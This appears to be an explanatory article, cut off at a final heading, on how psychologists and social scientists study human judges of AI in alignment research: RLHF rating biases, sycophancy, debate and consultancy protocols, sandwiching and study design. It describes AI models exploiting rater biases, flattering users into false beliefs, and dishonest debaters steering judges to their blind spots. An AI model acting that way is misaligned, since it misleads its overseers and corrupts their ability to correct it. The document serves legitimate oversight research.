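# Psychologists and Social Scientists in AI Alignment: Running Behavioural and Human-Subject Studies

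## What psychologists and social scientists study in AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want, including when nobody can check every output. Most alignment researchers come from machine learning, but much of the work depends on how well people judge an AI's answers, when they act on its advice, and how far it changes their minds. Psychologists and social scientists study these questions with experiments and surveys. They also test AI models with methods developed for human participants, and ask whether a model can take a participant's place in a study.

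The AI systems studied are mostly language models, which are large neural networks that take in text and compute which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers build them in two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then ran on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. A model that had also been through post-training produced Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

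### How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that uses people's judgements most directly. Developers first train the base model on sample questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Finally they have the language model produce answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this step.

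The rater's contribution to all this is very thin. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but as Lambert notes, developers have commonly boiled even that down to a plain A or B before training. To get from these choices to scores they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

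Here r is the score, and σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons.

This formula can be used to work out which rater errors do damage. Random errors largely average out. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and lapses of attention reverse 30% of the labels at random. A still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, and collecting more ratings makes its smaller lead more certain. Experiments on reward models roughly bear this out. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and the reward models they trained kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with a quarter of its labels randomised stayed close to the noise-free result on a standard benchmark,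 and fell to about chance only when all the labels were random. However, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found, in experiments on summaries and dialogue, that the quality of the final language model can drop sharply as noise rises.

Errors that raters share do not average out as the number of ratings grows. Suppose a short, correct answer A deserves to score one point higher than a long, padded answer B, but every rater gives B an extra point and a half for its length. A then wins only 38% of comparisons. A million more ratings would estimate that 38% more precisely but would not correct it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the general point that errors centred on the true preference fade as the dataset grows, while a consistent bias in one direction remains after aggregation,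 even when each rater's errors are independent of the others'.

The last training step then makes the problem worse, because it pushes the model towards answers that score well. In an idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × the difference in score), where β is how hard the developers optimise. Answer B's undeserved half-point lead raises its odds 1.6-fold at β = 1 and more than sevenfold at β = 4.

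Several such shared errors are well known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists raters' preferences for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones, and Lambert adds that raters give too much weight to an answer's opening. The best-studied error is probably the preference for agreement, which contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used public reward models to score replies that either agreed with or corrected users who had made a factual mistake. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and on those prompts stronger optimisation produced more agreement.

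RLHF is now only part of post-training. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code with tests, developers can reward the model for passing the check without using a rater. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. AI models also now do much of the rating, so human judgement has shifted to writing the instructions that AI raters follow and checking the quality of their ratings.

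### Work that people cannot check by looking

Even a careful rater often cannot tell which answer is better, although all of the above assumes they can. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

For example, a rater might compare two short programs that compute an average, one of which crashes when the list of numbers is empty. Both look fine, so the rater picks the one with tidier comments, and the language model learns to write tidy comments. Running the code could reveal the crash, but no one can test for a security hole they haven't thought of, and it may take a year to find out that a research plan is bad.

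*Scalable oversight* is the name for methods that let weaker supervisors judge correctly the work of a more capable AI. Most of them try to turn a hard judgement into an easier one. A second AI might point to line 4 and warn that it divides by zero when the list is empty; the rater then has only that one claim to check. The person who gives the verdict is the judge, and the fixed procedure by which the judge receives AI arguments or help is the protocol. (In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers; in consultancy a single AI argues for an answer that the experimenter has assigned to it.)

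Whether any of this works depends on the judge, and two biases often come up. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages this bias. A judge with it would believe the warning about line 4 even if line 4 were fine. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A judge with this bias who had settled on the tidy program would dismiss a correct warning. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) feared that with such a judge a debate could reward convincing falsehoods. Researchers have to measure how strong these biases are in a given protocol.

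### People and models in three roles

Studies in this field put people and models in three different roles, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge the evidence.

Many studies have human subjects. The researcher varies what they see or what help they get, and records what they decide. For example, UK AISI proposes studying whether raters rely on an AI assistant too little or too much, given how often it is right. Sometimes people also play the AI's part, as when human debaters stand in for AI debaters to test a protocol that current models cannot yet carry out. The researcher is still studying the judge's behaviour.

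Other studies treat the model as the subject. The researcher gives it a task or a questionnaire and treats its answers as behaviour to explain. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a framework paper that divides the wider field much as this section does, gives the example of having a model divide sums of money between itself and another player. The researcher tests whether its choices fit a rule of maximising its own payoff, the other player's, or some mixture, and whether the same rule predicts what it does in a different game.

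Researchers also study simulated participants, which are models prompted or trained to answer as a human participant would. For example, a team might prompt a model to answer a survey as a thousand different voters, then test whether the spread of answers matches that of a thousand real voters. One reason to doubt that it would is that AI-generated responses tend to over-represent young people with high incomes, as *AI Behavioral Science* mentions.

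The same data can be good evidence for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a model fills in a personality questionnaire and scores high on agreeableness. To a researcher studying the model itself, the score matters if it predicts how the model treats its users. To a researcher using the model as a substitute for human respondents, the score matters only if the kind of people being simulated would have scored the same.

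### Terms from experimental method

A few ideas from psychology recur in what follows. One imaginary study can illustrate them all. In it, a team wants to know whether an AI-written list of suspected bugs helps people judge code.

*Experimentology* (Frank, Braginsky and colleagues, 2023), a textbook of experimental method, describes experiments as studies that use *random assignment* to measure a causal effect. Here, random assignment means that chance alone decides which raters get the bug list. If raters could choose, the keener or more anxious ones might ask for it, and the team could no longer separate the effect of the list from the effect of being keen or anxious. The US Office of Research Integrity, in *Random Assignment*, warns researchers against the temptation to override the assignment for a participant who seems to need the help, because doing so undermines the study's conclusions.

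The *control condition* is a comparison group of raters who judge the same programs without the list. In a stricter control, raters would get a list of equal length with nothing useful in it, in case having any list makes people read more slowly and carefully.

In a *between-subjects* design, each rater works either with the list or without it. In a *within-subjects* design, each rater does some programs with the list and some without, which cancels out differences in skill between raters, so the study needs fewer of them. This design risks carry-over, because a rater who has seen ten bug lists knows what to look for and may do better on the eleventh program even without one. The team should at least vary the order.

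A *construct* is the unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure. "Trust in the assistant" is a construct, and a seven-point questionnaire item is only an indicator of it. *Reliability* is the consistency of scores across items, occasions or raters. If the same rater gives the same program a 2 on Monday and a 6 on Friday, the rating is not reliable. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after. A reliable test can still lack construct validity. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, points out that one could make a personality test perfectly reliable by recording the same number for everybody. An example from alignment is a "helpfulness" rating on which raters agree closely because they are all responding to length.

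*Preregistration* means that researchers write down their hypothesis, sample size and analysis, and file a dated copy, before they see the data. Our team could count a tie as half right or as wrong, keep or drop raters who finished in under a minute, and score confidence or only the final choice. If they make these choices after seeing the data, they can usually find some combination in which the bug list appears to help.

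### What each discipline brings

Experimental psychologists bring the designs just described and a large body of research on errors in human judgement. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues pick out three errors that they expect to distort the feedback used to train AI systems. Irrelevant alternatives shift people's preference between two options, an initial number pulls their later estimates towards it, and they stop searching once they find something good enough. The paper adds that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, so the size of each effect for AI answers is mostly unknown.

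Survey researchers know how sampling determines whom the answers represent and how the wording of a question affects the reply. They have also known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to AI training. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times and found very little relation between them on several issues. A rater who must choose between two replies on a contested moral question may also have no opinion, but the interface will record a preference anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is plainly better. But when they removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority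 verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

Psychometricians, who specialise in the theory and construction of tests, study what a score means and whether it means the same thing for everyone. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may rate consistently from week to week, so a reliability check would not reveal the problem, and their disagreement looks like a difference in values when it is partly a difference in how they read the question. What is missing is *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. Without it, the groups' scores cannot be compared, and the difficulty grows when one group consists of language models.

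## Deciding which alignment questions need a social scientist

The usual case for bringing psychologists and other social scientists into alignment comes from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote at OpenAI in 2019. Parts of it are now out of date, but readers can check each step of its argument separately, and the steps that still hold are a fairly good guide to which questions need experiments on people.

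### The argument

Irving and Askell start from the claim that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. People can still judge particular cases, so a developer can ask them many questions and train a model on the answers, as in RLHF. If people answered every question reliably and accurately, any remaining failures would be machine learning problems.

People don't answer that well, for several reasons. They have biases. They lack knowledge: to say whether an injury was malpractice, a rater may have to know both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more working out than anyone can manage. And sometimes the right answer depends on the community. In a trust game, where one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back, returning half may be correct in one place and not in another. Irving and Askell believe that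 a right answer still exists in such cases. They suggest it is what the person would say if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. (Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*, and the paper admits that it may not be well defined for actual people.)

The way of asking also changes the answers. A plain choice between A and B mostly gets a quick reaction, while a choice between A and B in light of some argument gets closer to the person's reasons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, even people's judgements of how wrong an action is can shift depending on whether the question contains the word "morally". A developer can't work out from theory alone which way of asking gets the best answers, so someone has to run the experiment. Irving and Askell thought that a background in machine learning was not enough to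 run it well.

That last step is the least secure, since a machine learning researcher could presumably learn experimental design, but the paper's own trials are decent evidence for it. In one, two debaters looked at a photograph and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could spoil the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar can't invent details that fast but an AI liar might do so easily. A less careful experimenter could have counted such wins as evidence that debate works.

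### Good judges and bad judges

Most of the paper is about debate, where a judge may be able to follow an argument they could never have come up with. Suppose the judge is choosing between Alaska and Bali for a holiday. One AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of either point but can now decide.

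Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. Judges who correct a bias once someone points it out would become less biased, while those who enjoy hearing their prejudices confirmed would have two very capable systems competing to confirm them. If this is right, there is a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm.

Majority voting gives a simple example of such a threshold. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which the paper mentions in connection with teams of judges, a panel of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors will reach the right verdict about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the panel is right about 2% of the time. Debate may not have such a clear threshold. The paper calls the threshold an intuition and acknowledges that the zone between success and failure could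 be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

Nobody knew in 2019 which side of the threshold people were on. Irving and Askell took some hope from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams. Among forecasters in general, a short training in probability still helped a year or two later. Perhaps researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. But events eventually show whether a forecast was right, whereas people want to use debate on questions where nothing will reveal the right answer. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't.

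They list seven things to find out:

1. How well do people judge debates with no selection or training?
2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without knowing the right answers?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can people learn to judge better, and from what kind of training?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well, and which wordings help?
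6. Do restrictions on the debaters, such as a rule that they stick to calm factual statements, make a debate easier to judge?
7. How should several judges work together: by voting, by talking it through, or by reviewing each other's reasoning?

The most important question is probably whether skill carries over, because a good score on physics questions with known answers is useful only if it helps predict performance on questions without known answers.

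The aim of these studies may be unfamiliar to a psychologist, since most social science tries to describe people as they are in everyday life. In these studies, the researcher may select judges, train them, or drop the ones who do badly, and it may be enough to learn that one protocol beats another without knowing how good either is in absolute terms.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge, with one debater arguing honestly and the other lying. Picking debaters at random would not be an adequate test, because the honest debaters might win only until the liars had practised.

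### Which steps have held up

Debate experiments now need human debaters much less. Around 2020, experimenters had to hire them, and the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on later work, recalls employing half of New York University's debate team. In the scheme that *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, one language model usually argues both sides.

Models can also do things in a debate that people can't. One variant lets a debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which exposes an opponent that has changed its story. This requires returning the opponent to an earlier state, which is possible only with a model. UK AISI accepts that human experiments can't fully reproduce the method.

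Programs and AI models now do much of the rating, so it is less accurate than it was to say that developers learn values by asking people. But *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, finds human judgement at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system and overseeing it in use. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about methods that seem to need few raters, such as filtering harmful material out of the pre-training data.

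Some of these jobs, such as supervising AI agents, are quite unlike judging a debate. Agents carry out long tasks on a computer, and their supervisors often have to approve one action after another. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), supervisors get "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. The seven questions hardly touch on this problem, though Voudouris and colleagues include limited attention among their five bottlenecks in human supervision. The other four are biased judgement, contested values, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the limits of the supervisor's expertise.

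Measurements of human judges could also go out of date, because people who talk to AI every day may come to judge it differently. Irving and Askell's reassurance that algorithms may change but humans will not now looks too confident.

### Could AI judges do the job?

The most serious objection to studying human judges is that AI judges may replace them. AI judges are cheap and fast, and they don't get bored. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* notes that leading developers even propose to automate alignment research, but it disputes that more capable AI is all this research needs.

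*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, but people do it reliably, so their answers can train an AI judge. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which people are systematically wrong. Suppose an AI researcher produces ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong, even though they look like separate evidence. A reviewer has to notice the shared theory and decide how much less weight to give the papers because of it.

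To train an AI judge for that task, a researcher needs to know where human judgement fails. If the judge learns from human verdicts, it picks up the human errors, and training pushes the remaining mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If it learns from easier tasks instead, someone has to check that its skill carries over to the hard one, which requires a trustworthy verdict on the hard task.

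Bowkis and colleagues expect that selecting and training human judges, and giving them better interfaces, won't be enough to solve the problem. They put more hope in protocols that break a hard judgement into easier ones, but they expect some of the pieces to need judgement calls on which experts disagree. So the objection seems right for tasks that a program can check, and for those where people are reliable and an AI judge has been shown to match them. For the rest, studies of human judgement are still necessary, if only to find out which tasks belong in which group.

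### What became of the call

OpenAI said in 2019 that it would hire social scientists to work on this full time, and several of its researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford. It is unclear how many social scientists OpenAI went on to hire. Irving did hire Beth Barnes, previously a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, to run the human debate experiments.

By the second half of that year OpenAI had a "Reflection-Humans" team, whose main researchers were Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how they began with something close to a standard psychology experiment: free-text debates, many crowdworkers as judges, and a statistical comparison with judges who had seen no debate or only a single explanation. They worried that the crowdworkers were rushing, but when they switched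 to very able judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each case, the debates still didn't work reliably.

So they put off the statistics for the time being. They debated among themselves and with a few contractors, looked for the trick that let the liar win, changed the rules to block it, and tried again. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Putting off the statistics was probably sensible, as there is little point in measuring precisely how badly a protocol works when anyone can see why it fails. But these trials can't show how often a trick would work on judges who hadn't helped to write the rules.

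The work then largely followed Irving, who moved to DeepMind and later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), an episode of the AXRP podcast, he said he had been wrong to keep the judge silent until the end in his original design, because judges need to ask questions and reveal their misunderstandings. He was also recruiting for a research post in cognitive science.

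In 2025 UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, published a cognitive science agenda that covers many of the seven questions. UK AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' answers, or let raters discuss a case first. It also asks whether giving raters more time improves their ratings enough to make up for collecting fewer. People can often tell from a human expert's tone and crispness whether the expert is trustworthy, even without understanding the subject, so UK AISI asks whether AI models give similar signals. Other questions concern testing new protocols on people, including whether small changes in what the judge sees can reverse the result.

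The Cognitive Science Society's 2026 proceedings include a workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, whose organisers still describe cognitive science's role in shaping leading AI systems as limited. Voudouris and colleagues set the workshop four questions. What should AI be aligned to, if people's values vary and change? How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones? How does talking to AI alter people's values? What do human ratings measure? The questions about supervision and ratings come fairly directly from Irving and Askell. The question about changing values conflicts with their assumption that humans will stay the same.

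### How many jobs there are

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, objected to the 2019 paper's title in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. Readers took the title to mean that the field needed social scientists of every kind, but Gates thought it described perhaps zero to two openings a year, for people who had roughly a PhD in quantitative cognitive science and could also program. An applicant for one such job at DeepMind told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research with human subjects.

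Some commenters replied that the number of funded jobs is a poor measure of how many people the problem needs. One, who said they had no expertise, guessed that the field could absorb more than 5,000 social scientists over 30 years. Another had worked on AI safety projects for the British government and found the sociologists on the team very useful, which suggests that policy work can use people from a wider range of backgrounds.

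There seems to be no public count of openings since then, but individual adverts give some idea. UK AISI now has a Human Influence team that runs large randomised trials on persuasion, advice from chatbots and people's relationships with AI. In 2026 it advertised a six-month research assistant contract at £65,000 to £75,000 a year. Applicants needed experience of planning human experiments, strong Python or R, advanced statistics, and knowledge of how leading models are trained and evaluated. An advert for a research engineer in societal impacts, by contrast, listed experience of experiments on people and AI as desirable but not required. The Google DeepMind team that grew partly out of Irving's old group has advertised for research scientists and engineers, with engineers making up more of the first round.

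Gates's estimate of the numbers is probably too low by now, since one institute has a whole team doing this work. The description of the skills is less out of date. Far fewer of these jobs are open to social scientists who can't program.

### Sorting the questions

A team can decide what evidence it needs by asking what would make its claim false. If a logical counterexample would disprove the claim, it needs a proof. If different model behaviour would disprove it, the team should train or test a model. If the claim depends on what people judge, notice or want, it needs human data.

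Many proposals contain all of these at once, and the sensible thing is to split them up. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the questions that might come up in a debate. If questions arrived at random, that judge would be right 99% of the time. But a dishonest debater who knew which 1% to aim for could steer every debate there and win every time. UK AISI's alignment team hopes to design a protocol that detects when errors on such a small, unknown share of questions could reverse the verdict, and then reports that it is uncertain. The claims behind such a protocol call for different evidence:

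| Claim | Evidence | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| If judges are wrong on at most 1% of questions, the protocol either gives the right answer or reports uncertainty | Proof | Theorist |
| Training produces debaters that play the protocol well | Training runs | Machine learning researcher |
| Judges really are wrong on at most 1% of questions | Experiment on people | Experimental psychologist |
| People who judge physics debates well also judge legal ones well | Repeated tests of the same people | Psychometrician |
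| The answers that judges call "better" are the ones the public would want | Representative survey | Survey researcher |

Teams are most likely to go wrong in establishing the 1% error rate. An average over a convenient set of questions would not establish it, because the proof covers the whole range of questions that debaters can raise, and the errors may be concentrated in questions the sample missed. The psychologist and the theorist therefore have to agree on that range before anyone recruits participants. If the experiment then gives an error rate of 8%, the theorist needs a protocol that tolerates 8%, or the psychologist needs better judges.

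The experiment also needs correct answers to score against. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for an expert and hard for a novice, or research problems whose solutions appeared too late to be in the model's training data. Subject specialists have to choose these and confirm the answers.

The machine learning researchers can't finish building the debaters and then hand them to the psychologist. The study needs to measure how well judges do against debaters that have learned to win, and a debater that has learned to persuade student judges may not properly test a trained panel. Each time the psychologist changes the judges or the instructions, someone may have to retrain the debaters, so the team should plan for several rounds of changes and retraining.

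## Designing a study of people judging an AI that knows more than they do

Any study of this kind starts with questions that the judge can't answer alone but somebody else can. A design called *sandwiching* is based entirely on such questions.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality judgements out of the model by any method except asking the experts, who only grade the results at the end. For example, GPT-3, a language model of the time, had absorbed more medical text than any layperson, but it tended to answer medical questions like a random internet user. Laypeople would try to get good medical advice out of it, and doctors would then grade the advice.

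Cotra expected that methods that worked in sandwiching experiments, on several tasks and for people of different ability, would probably keep working once models surpassed the best experts. Sandwiching can't test this, because no expert would then know enough to mark the results.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test, in a simplified form, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of expert markers, and their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One task consisted of specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other, QuALITY, consisted of questions about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

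| Share of answers right | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, which was encouraging, but the study was small. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person did too well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but dropping the strongest people makes it harder to spot cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor never would. On MMLU, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy.

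### The task

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine things to look for in a task for a debate experiment, and most of them apply to other protocols as well:

1. The experimenter knows the true answer.
2. The false answer is plausible, so the judge can't simply see which is right.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise it would be enough to ask the judge.
4. A full proof of the right answer is too long for the debate. Otherwise one debater could write it out and ignore the other.
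5. The judge can check some facts. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be hopeless.
6. There are no "tells", such as tone of voice or a long pause, that would expose a human liar but not an AI.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for the statistics.
8. The task tests a known bias (optional).
9. The task is realistic (ideally).

Several of these requirements conflict. Irving and Askell describe the first two as "not too hard" and "not too easy", and the judge can often guess the answer to a question when that answer is beyond dispute. Realism makes it harder to find enough questions with known answers. Letting the judge check facts can undo the debaters' advantage, because a judge with a search engine may just look up the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let participants search the web in *Confirmation bias*, but first reworded the legal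 and medical questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search box.

A question that tests a known bias can be too easy to settle for a debate study. For example, psychologists know a lot about how people choose between a certain $2 and a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. But one line of arithmetic shows that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average, so a dishonest debater has few ways to mislead the judge.

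Removing tells can also make it harder for debaters to correct a judge's misunderstanding. Irving and Askell tried a debate on a question in theoretical computer science and showed most of the judges only the finished transcript, to hide the debaters' hesitations. Even the one layperson who was present during the debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding and so couldn't correct it. In their second attempt, one judge asked questions throughout, and a second set of judges then read the transcript.

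AI debaters don't hesitate, but because developers train them to be truthful, a model that has to defend a falsehood may reword it until both debaters agree. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by tying each claim to a broader position. For example, a debater arguing that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research on supersonic aircraft had to stay consistent with the view that such aircraft never existed.

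### Where the AI's advantage comes from

The simplest way to give the AI an advantage is to show it a text that the judge can't see or can't finish in time. The experimenter then knows exactly what the judge is missing, and can use ordinary questions and ordinary people. But the judge may do better only because the debaters quote the useful passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's lead over consultancy shrinks when judges can see the passage, so some of the gain probably comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

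The advantage can also be expertise, as when laypeople judge answers about surgery or contract law. This is closer to the real problem, because a judge may have every relevant fact on the screen and still not know what to conclude. Such a study costs more because the team has to pay specialists.

Carro and colleagues relied on the AI's general capability to create the knowledge gap. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and recruited judges without expertise in them. An AI chosen this way may also be more persuasive, as one would be outside an experiment. But the experimenter can't say how large the gap is, or whether the AI knows the answer to a particular question. Carro and colleagues inferred the gap between debaters and AI judges from benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge is a limited measure.

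Whichever source a team chooses, it should measure how often the judges are right unaided and how often the AI is right when asked directly. If the two figures are close, the study isn't about supervising a more capable AI. These measurements go out of date with each new model, so a team that reuses old questions has to measure again.

### The protocol

| Protocol | What the judge gets | What can go wrong |
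|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments from two AIs for opposing answers | The judge favours whoever speaks last |
| Consultancy | Arguments from one AI for an assigned answer, right half the time | The AI argues half-heartedly for answers it would reject |
| Open consultancy | Arguments from one AI for the answer it prefers | The judge simply believes it |
| Free conversation | A chat with the AI about anything relevant | Every judge receives different information |
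| AI critiques | An answer, and a list of its possible faults | The critic invents faults |

Small details of a protocol can affect the result. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds, because judges may favour the second speaker. They also prepared each debate in both orders. Debaters had three turns of at most 100 words, which kept the reading short enough to hold people's attention.

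When an assistant offers several kinds of help, a single comparison with unaided judges can't show which kind matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for people checking whether AI-written sentences are accurate. It could show search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. They gave separate groups different combinations. On the sentences the AI was least certain about, only search results plus quotations significantly improved accuracy over unaided judging.

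### The baseline

The choice of comparison can decide whether a protocol appears to work. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, s the share of those right answers that the judge accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. Then:

judge's accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × c

A judge who always defers to the AI accepts every right answer and catches no wrong ones (s = 1, c = 0), so that judge's accuracy is p. Under consultancy, p is 50% by design, so the judge scores 50%. Under open consultancy with a model that is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%.

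Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and catches 50% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the judge scores 65%, which is 15 points better than deferring to the AI on every answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the judge scores 72.5%, which is 2.5 points worse than deferring. To beat deferring at that level of accuracy, a judge has to catch wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who rejects 20% of its right answers scores worse than one who defers, even if they catch every error.

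Consultancy is therefore an easy baseline to beat. Judges' accuracy under consultancy fell from 51% to 49% in Carro and colleagues' experiments, and from 61.4% to 60.0% in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Neither drop is surprising, since the advice is wrong half the time. Debate did better in both studies, but this doesn't show that debate is better than asking the AI a question and believing the reply.

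Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy because it doesn't force the AI to defend answers it rejects, which would weaken the comparison. Roger (2024) coined the term in *Open consultancy* and wanted an even harder test, in which developers first train the AI to be as convincing as possible. Most experimenters skip that training. Even so, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern leading model. The 2026 debate study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its baseline is ordinary consultancy.

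Consultancy's one advantage is that it produces as many wrong answers as right ones, so the experimenter can study both equally well. A team using open consultancy could get a similar benefit by adding questions that the AI gets wrong, then weighting the results to match its true error rate, but participants may notice the extra errors and become unusually suspicious.

The study should also include unaided judges and the AI alone as comparisons. The unaided group is best run at the same time as the others, because unaided accuracy can rise over time, and a useless assistant would then look helpful against an older baseline. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, who had had more practice by then, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

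### The judge's first answer

In most of these studies, judges give an answer and a confidence rating before they get any help, and again afterwards. Without the first answer, an experimenter can't tell whether the debate convinced a judge or the judge already knew the answer.

Carro and colleagues balanced their groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. This let them count how often debate corrected judges and how often it misled them. They didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed. In one condition, the final question was about a different claim on the same topic, to test whether judges had revised their view of the topic or only of the debated claim.

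When a study selects people who start out wrong, their accuracy can rise even without help. Judges in the main debate condition went from 41.3% right to 57.6%, but a group that starts at 41% and just guesses again would be expected to reach about 50%. Comparison with the consultancy group can't rule this out, because that group started at 51%, where guessing again wouldn't be expected to raise accuracy. A group that answers twice with no help in between would show how much of the rise happens anyway.

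Asking for a first answer can also change the judge's behaviour. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that people rely less blindly on an AI if they have to decide for themselves before seeing its advice. A supervisor at work may never make that initial decision. Researchers can test for this effect by leaving out the first question for a random part of each group and comparing the final answers.

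### What to score

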